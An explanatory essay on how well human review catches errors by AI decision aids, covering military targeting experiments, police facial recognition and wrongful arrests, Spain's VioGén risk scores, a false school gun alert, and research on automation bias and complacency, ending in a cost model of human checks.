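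Participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause a lot of incidental harm to civilians and their property (collateral damage), but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

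The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to a computer because it is a computer. Legal and ethical writers often assume this without experiments to support it, as Shereshevsky complains. But the result is weaker evidence that soldiers trust the computer too little. The lower approval rate would count as algorithm aversion only if the computer was the more reliable adviser, which the rate itself doesn't show.

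People can also be averse to a machine and still trust it too much. Suppose that officers approve 80 out of 100 strikes recommended by colleagues and 70 out of 100 recommended by software, and that only 50 of the targets in each group are correctly identified. The officers trust the software less than their colleagues, but they still follow its advice to strike at least 20 misidentified targets. Comparing officers' trust in two advisers therefore can't establish how much they should trust either.

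Shandler and colleagues report that explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A good explanation should raise approval of sound recommendations and lower approval of poor ones. An officer who learns that a recommendation rests on one intercepted call and a year-old photograph, for example, should become less willing to approve it. The disappearance of an average gap doesn't show whether explanations had both effects.

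Press reports from Gaza give a very different impression of Israeli practice. A reader of *AI for Military Support*, Schneier's (2026) blog post about the study, wondered whether the personnel had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny, and cited reports that operators approved targets from an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an experiment on individual officers might miss the problem entirely, because an officer could faithfully check each recommendation against a standard that senior commanders had set too low.

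### Soldiers who can see for themselves

Participants in the Israeli study depended on information from someone or something else, but in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested soldiers who could also look at the target themselves. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, showing an unknown person with a weapon or with something harmless such as a camera or phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

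Some clips carried boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software produces. Dobos and colleagues made some labels correct and others incorrect, and left the remaining clips unlabelled. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The wrong labels apparently did no harm, but the correct ones did not measurably improve the trainees' decisions overall, and the trainees could have used the help. In one set of clips, they did far worse when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, as their format suggests, then in the sharper footage the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. A label identifying the camera gave them the information they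 needed. If the lack of improvement holds up, it is under-reliance with serious consequences.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its margin of error is wide enough that, for the same clips, correct labels could have cut the odds of a right decision by a third or raised them by half, relative to the average clip. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, to prevent blind trust. They suggest the warning may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether, but testing that would require a second group who didn't receive it.

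### Stated trust and actual use

Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment that asked US service members about a hypothetical war between the United States and an adversary of similar strength. They questioned the merits of teaming with machines in such a war. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it would be regulated.

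People's answers about how much they trust AI may not predict what they do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared answers with behaviour in 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. The automation was 90% reliable in two trials and 70% reliable in the other two.

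Aviators who trusted technology more in general also reported more trust in this automation. But neither kind of trust, nor the automation's reliability, predicted how much they used it. Their use depended far more on the task, and they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Greater use of the automation improved their scores but didn't make them feel less busy.

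People who rely on automation appropriately should use it more when it is more reliable, at least once they can tell that it is. These aviators didn't, but they had only five minutes at a time to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability. With 17 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The automation also carried out tasks for them rather than recommending decisions. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a commander could use a trust questionnaire to predict who will over-rely on a machine.

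### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. The Israeli study compared AI advice with human advice, the Australian one compared labels with no labels, and the West Point one measured how often people followed wrong advice. The same soldier could prefer a human adviser to a machine, ignore labels on a clear picture, and occasionally follow a wrong suggestion about an aircraft.

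The studies also differ in their stakes and in whether one answer is safer. Someone who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey loses nothing, and neither answer is obviously safer. In the Israeli experiments, participants could refuse a strike, which spares civilians even if the recommendation was sound. That might explain why the preference for human officers grew with the expected harm to civilians. The result may not carry over to air defence, where refusing to fire can be the deadlier mistake, and an officer who hesitates over a strike on an apartment building might immediately trust a machine that reports an incoming missile.

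People also seem to follow advice less when they have other evidence. Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers were uncertain about what they had seen and gave way to a robot whose advice had no basis. The Australian trainees could watch a moving picture and apparently relied on what they saw. Most operators in a real strike are closer to the volunteers' position, because they see a processed summary of intelligence that others collected. The Australian result may therefore apply better to a gunner than to an officer approving a target list.

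The adviser's accuracy also matters, as does what participants knew about it. In the aircraft experiments, the suggestions were right only half the time, too seldom to be useful in practice, although the researchers described some of the advisers as well tested. The Australian trainees received an explicit warning. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the adviser is often wrong may therefore make people look more careful than they would be with a better system.

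Time pressure is harder to assess because researchers have rarely varied it alone. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and it is reasonable to rely on an adviser when an important feature is hidden. The West Point error counts exclude the harder rounds, so they cover only rounds in which cadets had a few seconds and enough visual information to check the advice. Those cadets were in a better position than a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a radar display.

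Most of this evidence comes from surveys or something close to them. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey. Even with a faithful replica of the software, participants knew that no one would die and that no commander was waiting for the next target. The Australian simulation was more vivid, but participants were still only clicking on film clips. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. People may think harder when lives depend on the answer, or they may be more cautious in front of researchers than they would be during a long night shift.

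### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies shows what happens when advice passes through several people, as it usually does. An experiment that gives each participant clearly marked AI advice can't reproduce an error like the one over the Chinese ship, where the officers didn't know the advice came from AI.

These studies also leave out orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be bad even when no individual is biased. They suggest experiments with teams, and with sergeants and more senior officers. A twelve-minute survey can't show whether a cadet who resists bad advice would still do so under a superior who wants 50 targets by morning.

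The West Point study also couldn't measure errors of omission. Its participants always gave their own answer before receiving a suggestion, so they never had to notice something the machine had missed. Someone who is good at rejecting wrong advice might still be bad at spotting such omissions.

The largest gap in the evidence is how people behave after weeks or months with a system that is nearly always right. The West Point cadets judged ten aircraft each, the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of film, and the aviators used the automation for 20 minutes. None of them had time to settle into a routine. An operator who has seen 2,000 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to trust the next one and to find checking it tedious. These experiments don't show whether such operators still notice an error, which is probably the most important question about over-reliance in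 military use.

The gap has a practical cause. Suppose a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations. To observe 50 errors, a researcher would need about 10,000 recommendations, which would take 100 hours to review at 36 seconds each. Researchers who have only a few minutes with a class of cadets have to make the system fail much more often, which gives participants more reason to stay alert.

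## What happens when police act on AI output?

Police have arrested innocent people after face searches even when detectives had plenty of time to check the match. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 and said the man police wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in custody. His lawyer told prosecutors she had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene, but they continued the case for a time before it collapsed.

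Anyone could have noticed an eight-inch difference in height without understanding face recognition. The mistake may have started with the software, but several people then had a chance to correct it.

### From a poor image to an arrest

A facial recognition search can go wrong because of the image a user submits. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its findings on searches of stored images. Its auditors found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces in them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Blurring removes some of the detail that distinguishes one person from another, so more strangers will seem to match.

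New York investigators have reportedly run facial recognition searches using public photographs of celebrities who resembled a suspect. The software then looks for matches to the celebrity's face instead of the suspect's. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites press reports of this practice and says it breaks department policy.

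British police compare the probe image with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million face records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more lookalikes. Someone therefore has to set a threshold, the similarity score below which the software shows no candidate. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce racial bias, then reversed the change after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had reason to complain, but the lower threshold also gave examiners more wrong faces to reject.

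At that lower setting, the National Physical Laboratory found a large bias. When the person searched for was not in the database, the algorithm still returned a false candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In its summary of the tests, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office wrote that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from this bias.

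Careful examiners would reduce the harm, but they wouldn't remove the disparity. In 10,000 such searches, the software would return false candidates about 4 times for white people and 550 times for Black people. If examiners caught 95% of these, regardless of race, they would still pass on 0.2 false matches for white people and about 27 for Black people, the same ratio as before.

Forces don't always use their best examiners either. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury over a crime in a city he said he had never visited, after confusing him with another man of South Asian heritage. The force had about 40 trained super-recognisers, people with an unusual ability to compare and remember faces. Mick Neville, who trains super-recognisers, told New Statesman (2026) that nobody consulted them before the arrest. He blames institutional laziness and an unwillingness to question the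 technology. Neville has a professional interest in forces using super-recognisers more, but it is hard to see why the force didn't consult the ones it had.

#### Why a witness may not correct the match

After an examiner passes on a name, detectives often show a witness a set of photographs that includes the suspect. This check is less independent of the search than it seems. The witness's memory played no part in the search, but the software chose the suspect because he resembles the culprit, while the other people in the lineup were chosen only to fit a general description. A witness with an imperfect memory may pick whoever looks most like the culprit, so if the search has found a lookalike, the witness is likely to pick him too.

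This seems to have happened in the Williams case, since The New York Times reported that the victim picked him out of a set of photographs. It may also explain the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida in August 2024. Police believed a man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search on the surveillance footage. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, reported that the software gave a 93% match with Dillon, who lived on the other side of the state. Witnesses then chose his photograph. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

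The 93% was a similarity score, and in a database of millions several strangers might score as high. A detective, or a judge reading a warrant application, could easily misread it as meaning there was only a 7% chance of a mistake. The lineup then made the case look stronger but added little evidence. Evidence of where Dillon was that day would have been a better check.

In 2020, Detroit police relied on a witness who knew even less about the crime when they arrested Robert Williams (no relation to Trevis) for stealing watches. His old driving licence photo was only the ninth most likely match on the software's list, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. A security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft itself then picked him from a lineup, so the lineup in effect repeated the software's comparison of his face with the footage.

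### How well do people compare faces?

Most people are poor at matching photographs of strangers, including many who do it for a living. White and colleagues (2015) gave people a probe image and a list of candidates that real passport software had selected from a large database. Participants made errors on over half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

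The task was hard because the software had already removed the easy cases. A random stranger usually looks obviously different from the suspect, but the ten most similar people in a database of millions don't. As algorithms improve and databases grow, the false candidates should become more convincing, which may make the examiner's job harder.

The software's result can also influence how a person compares two faces. Howard and colleagues (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, identifying the pair as the same person or different people. The label moved their ratings by about a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted human identification less.

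Howard and colleagues also found that the volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with the label as without it, so they had not stopped paying attention. But the label changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. Training that tells examiners to look harder won't help much if they are already looking and have lowered their standard without noticing.

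Confidence scores seem to have a similar effect. In a simulated police search published in 2025, volunteers compared a culprit's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. Volunteers tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the culprit, and they wrongly identified that candidate most often. Information suggesting that a candidate was guilty, also assigned at random, had the same effect. Trained examiners might resist the scores better than these volunteers did, but detectives usually aren't trained examiners.

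The same people can rely on an AI system both too much and too little. Carragher and Hancock (2023) asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and gave them the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The volunteers became more accurate with its help but still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions.

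#### Combining an examiner with an algorithm

Combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's can improve accuracy when the two are made separately. Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked 57 forensic facial examiners, along with other groups, to rate 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners had three months and could use their normal tools. The researchers then averaged each examiner's ratings with an algorithm's scores. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined.

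Averaging helped because examiners and algorithms judged independently and tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Howard's volunteers saw the label before they judged, so its errors influenced their ratings. A police force could preserve this independence by having the examiner record a judgement before seeing any score or rank.

Even so, the gain would probably be smaller in a police search. Phillips and colleagues chose their pairs in advance, whereas in a search the software picks each candidate because its score is high. Adding that score to the examiner's rating partly counts the same fact twice. A second algorithm not used in the search might be more useful, unless it was trained on much the same data and makes the same errors on lookalikes.

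### What inspectors found in 2026

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the HMICFRS inspection, reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 31, 2026. About 216,000 of them (74%) returned at least one possible match, and someone then had to decide whether a face was the right one.

Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew, but the inspectors found that they "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries". In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

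These findings undermine the Home Office's defence of the system. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a minister had told Parliament that a match was only ever one piece of intelligence in a wider investigation. That is the rule, but investigators who don't know it can't safeguard against a biased algorithm. How much this weakens the defence depends on how many investigators didn't know the rule, and "some" could mean 1% or 30%.

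The same inspectorate had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" face searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The two positions are compatible, because face searches can help police solve many crimes even if officers sometimes misuse them. But forces that expand their use before training investigators will increase misuse as well as the number of crimes solved.

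The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found similar weaknesses in its own audits. Forces complied better with data protection standards when they used live facial recognition than when they searched stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations and asked for clearer training, records and senior oversight. Police may have been more careful with live cameras because they attract more protest than searches of stored images, which happen in an office away from the public.

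New York City's Department of Investigation, which oversees the police through an inspector general, reported on November 17 that the police department largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had weak procedures for face recognition. According to CaraComp, the police Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face analyses in 2025, and about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review. Under police department policy, a match is "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest".

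A missing review is a failure of procedure, but it isn't clear how many errors the review would catch. It would probably catch more if the supervisor had to ask what else connected the person to the crime, instead of comparing the same two faces again. In the Trevis Williams case, asking about his height would probably have been enough to catch the error.

### How often does a search lead to a wrongful arrest?

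Nobody can calculate from the known cases how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications through face recognition in the United States, six of them of Black people. Legal Aid lawyers in New York say they alone have seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. The two counts clearly use different methods, and neither includes people whose cases never reached those lawyers or researchers.

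Even a complete count of wrongful arrests wouldn't give a rate without the number of searches or arrests to compare it with. Suppose New York police ran 26,000 searches in each of those five years, or 130,000 in total. Seven wrongful arrests would be one per 18,600 searches. But most searches presumably don't end in an arrest. If only one in fifty did, police would have made 2,600 arrests after a search, and about one in 370 of those would have been wrongful. Both rates use invented numbers. They also assume that Legal Aid saw every wrongful arrest, so the true rate could be much higher.

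A useful estimate would take a random sample of searches, including those where nobody complained, and follow each one up to find out whether the match was right. That requires records, but HMICFRS found that police don't always log their searches, and Scottish police hold almost no data on their use, according to Computer Weekly. The lack of records also weakens the case for the technology. Gikay (2026), in evidence to a Home Office consultation, argues that live and stored-image recognition have proved effective in catching suspects. They surely have in many cases, but an arrest count doesn't show how many of those people police would have found anyway, or how many arrests were mistaken.

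### Live alerts

Live facial recognition cameras scan everyone who passes, and most of those people are not suspects. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using the technology as of March 2026, according to POST. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains that an alert alone is not enough for an arrest, because the officer needs reasonable grounds.

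Even an accurate system can produce many false alerts when few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the list. The system detects 90% of those on the list, and it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

An officer can therefore expect slightly more than half of alerts to be wrong, even though the system falsely flags only 0.01% of innocent passers-by. The assumptions are realistic for some settings. In tests published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory found that the Metropolitan Police's system detected 89% of people on a watchlist. With a list of 10,000 people, it falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

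Recent police figures look much better than the example.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per 100,000 faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 53% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, five-month trial | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.7 | Up to about 7% |
| Holyhead ferry port, November 10–12, 2025 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 | No alerts |

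The London figures come from the force's annual report on live facial recognition, which counts 2,077 alerts. Compared with the example, false alerts were about 30 times rarer and correct alerts were about seven times more common, at 66 per 100,000 faces instead of 9. The force seems to have used a strict threshold and placed its cameras where wanted people were likely to pass. On a quiet street with nobody wanted nearby, a larger share of the same software's alerts would be false.

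The error rate for police camera alerts in Western Australia depends heavily on the denominator. Bot Mutiny reports that police there made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. Dividing nine by all the faces scanned gives an error rate of 0.0007%. If each arrest came from one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 7% of the alerts were wrong. The real share is probably lower, since a correct alert need not end in an arrest. The first rate measures how likely the camera is to flag a passer-by wrongly, while the second is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the way police calculated their error rate.

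The Holyhead result, from the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, provides very little evidence about accuracy. At the error rate in the worked example, 2,038 faces would produce 0.2 false alerts on average, so zero is the most likely result. Zero would be unsurprising even if the true rate were as bad as one in 700. Larger totals are more informative, and forces in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces in 613 deployments by late September 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025).

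Police can't tell from these deployments how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody records a wanted person who walks past without an alert. They can estimate this by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them through the crowd, as the National Physical Laboratory did. A low number of false alerts doesn't rule out bias either. Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged were Black. The sample is small, and the result depends partly on who walked past the cameras, but it is a reason to keep checking. Essex Police paused its live deployments after it identified potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

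#### What an officer does with a false alert

If only one alert in 200 is false, an officer may go months without seeing a false one. The military experiments were too short to reproduce such long gaps. An officer on the street also has only moments to compare two images.

Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, met officers in that position near London Bridge in 2024. The BBC reported that they held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. The officers corrected the error without arresting him, but he had to supply the evidence himself, and someone without a passport to hand might have waited much longer.

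Thompson took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court and lost. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that the judges considered only the legal points he had raised. The force's commissioner called the ruling an important victory for public safety, but it did not settle whether officers handle false alerts well. To find out, the police would have to record how long each wrongly flagged person was held and what persuaded the officer to let them go.

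### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Police also use software to decide whom to protect, and the worst mistake in these decisions is usually to do too little. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that an abusive partner will attack a woman again. An officer interviews the woman and completes a questionnaire. For most of the system's history, the software then assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which determined how much protection police would give her.

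Officers kept the software's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a group that examines algorithms. They could raise the level but not lower it. This rule makes sense if police worry more about missing a dangerous man than about wasting a patrol. It also makes the 95% hard to interpret, because officers who thought a level was too high had no way to record that.

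The New York Times reported in 2024 that Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed found that 55 of the women had been rated as being at low or negligible risk. With so many women in the low categories, even a good system could produce this result, so it does not prove that the scores are useless.

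In a hypothetical example, 80,000 women have a low risk score and one in 10,000 of them is killed in a year, while 10,000 women have a higher score and six of them are killed. Eight women die in the first group and six in the second, so more than half of the victims had a low score, even though the women with a higher score faced six times the danger. Real figures are harder to interpret because police protection prevents some killings in the higher-scoring group.

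The judicial review therefore can't show whether officers should have raised more scores. To find out, researchers would need to compare women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left alone, and see who was attacked again. If the raised scores predicted later attacks better than the software's scores did, the officers' judgement would be improving the predictions. It might improve them a lot when a frightened woman plays down the abuse on the questionnaire and the officer notices.

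### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, police pointed guns at a teenager because of a false AI alert, even though a person had checked the alert and correctly rejected it. Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera footage for weapons, flagged him as carrying a gun when he had been holding an empty crisp packet.

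The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, who apparently didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived in several cars, drew their weapons and handcuffed Allen. They searched him, found nothing and later showed him the image that had set off the alert.

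Omnilert maintained that the system had worked as intended, because it was meant to flag a possible weapon quickly for people to verify. That fairly describes the software and the first human check. But the principal received the alert before the reviewers had finished, so their decision could help only if it reached her before she acted. The analyst's note about the school in Minab also failed to arrive in time, although there were years to pass it on, compared with minutes at Kenwood.

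The arrangement was closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop, because the response went ahead unless a cancellation arrived in time. The district could have sent the alert to the reviewers alone and told the principal only if they confirmed it. In a real shooting, this would delay the police by the length of the review. A 20-second delay may be worth accepting to avoid sending armed officers to a child with a snack, but the delay is much harder to justify if reviewers sometimes need five minutes or nobody is at the desk.

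## Why does a human check fail, and when does it help?

A human check often fails because the reviewer never looks at the evidence that would expose the machine's mistake. A reviewer may also look at the evidence and believe the machine anyway, which leaves the same record of approval. Psychologists have tried to separate these two causes, mostly using flight simulations, medical images and letters on a screen rather than targets or suspects.

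### Less searching once the machine has answered

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple flight simulation in which 80 students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

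The aid caused new kinds of error. Students with it missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. The aid was still worth having overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

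The students might have followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges, or because they checked and believed the aid instead. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a task that didn't require them to check the gauges. She asked them to imagine flying a plane with one failing engine, where the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine it was. She told them how reliable each source was and had them choose 18 times, varying the reliabilities. They mostly followed the more reliable source and, on average, didn't prefer the computer.

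This suggests that the first group hadn't checked. The evidence is indirect, since these were different students who had no joystick to distract them. But if the same is true of targeting officers, telling them to be more sceptical will do little unless they also open the second source.

Later work supports the emphasis on checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. In one, on selecting job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues found that people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning people that the AI could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect. This last result raises doubts about whether armed forces can expect a commander's formal accountability to produce a careful review.

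### Rare errors and wandering attention

Reviewers who do look can still miss an error if errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing good software is in a similar position, because few of its recommendations are wrong.

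Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine what changes when targets become rare. On average, people could still tell targets from harmless items about as well, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Novices did not differ reliably from professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

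Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether participants had just been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, wandering attention accounted for the larger part of the rare-target effect.

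A reviewer who demands more evidence before objecting will miss more errors but also reject fewer sound recommendations, while one whose attention has drifted misses errors without that benefit. Caruso and colleagues have far more data than the mind-wandering experiment, in which only 27 people searched for the rare target. But both changes could happen on the same night shift, and a long run of correct recommendations would encourage both.

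### The effort of checking

Researchers used to think that automation bias arose mainly when people had several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice took a lot of work to verify. They concluded that the bias seems to be associated with mental load in general. This was a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence was patchy because few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

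In an experiment with doctors' prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and that they also acted on wrong alerts. Neither a more complex task nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. Perhaps the effort of checking matters more than the difficulty of the case. Looking up a drug may take as long for a patient with one prescription as for a patient with eight. If so, in targeting, the number of databases an analyst has to open would matter more than how complicated the battle is.

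### Accurate systems and fading skill

The better a system gets, the less reason people have to check it. Psychologists call the resulting lack of vigilance complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias overlap and reflect the same underlying attentional processes.

When software is rarely wrong, an analyst with other urgent work may be right to skip most checks, but can't tell which ones to skip. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer will spend an average of 167 hours for each error found, even if the reviewer never misses one.

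People can become complacent about a machine even when they don't overrate it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Duan and colleagues in which people carried trust learned with one AI over to others, which they don't usually do with human colleagues. An operator could therefore trust an untested model too readily when it replaces a familiar one.

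Over longer periods, reviewers may also lose the ability to judge. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work leaves people with the unusual cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people in medicine may likewise be unprepared when control returns to them.

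In a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarise, experience reduced the effect of wrong AI advice but didn't eliminate it. When the AI misread a mammogram, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, while that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The study compared people with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined through using AI. That part of Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but testing it would require studies that follow the same people for years.

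### When is a check worth having?

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it obstructs. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The check helps, on average, when

*e* × *d* × (cost of a wrong action) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (cost of a wrong rejection) + (cost of a review).

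Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, with *e* = 2%, *d* = 50% and *f* = 5%. The reviewer catches 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also rejects 49 of the 980 correct ones. Ignoring the burden of reviewing, the check is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than 4.9 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the burden of each review is 3% as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold rises to 7.9.

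Many police decisions would pass this test easily. Suppose a force considers one wrongful arrest as bad as losing 20 good leads. Preventing ten wrongful arrests is then worth 200 good leads, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 49, which leaves a net gain of 151. The check is worthwhile if the force values that gain more than the resources it spends on 1,000 reviews. A strike on a fixed building may pass even more easily, because wrongly rejecting it might only delay it until someone takes a newer photograph.

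A human check can also fail in air defence. If letting a missile through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, this reviewer does much more harm than good, preventing 10 bad shots but letting 49 missiles past. Adding a person doesn't by itself make the system safer, though a better reviewer might reverse this result.

The three quantities also affect one another. Better software lowers *e*, which leaves fewer errors to catch but about as many correct recommendations to reject. The work on rare targets suggests that reviewers will also object less often as errors become rarer, which would lower both *d* and *f*. The usual statistical model of such decisions assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence. Under that model, if the reviewer in the example became reluctant enough to reject only 1% of correct recommendations, with no change in ability, *d* would fall from 50% to about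 25%.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | Errors caught per 1,000 | Correct recommendations rejected | Cost ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
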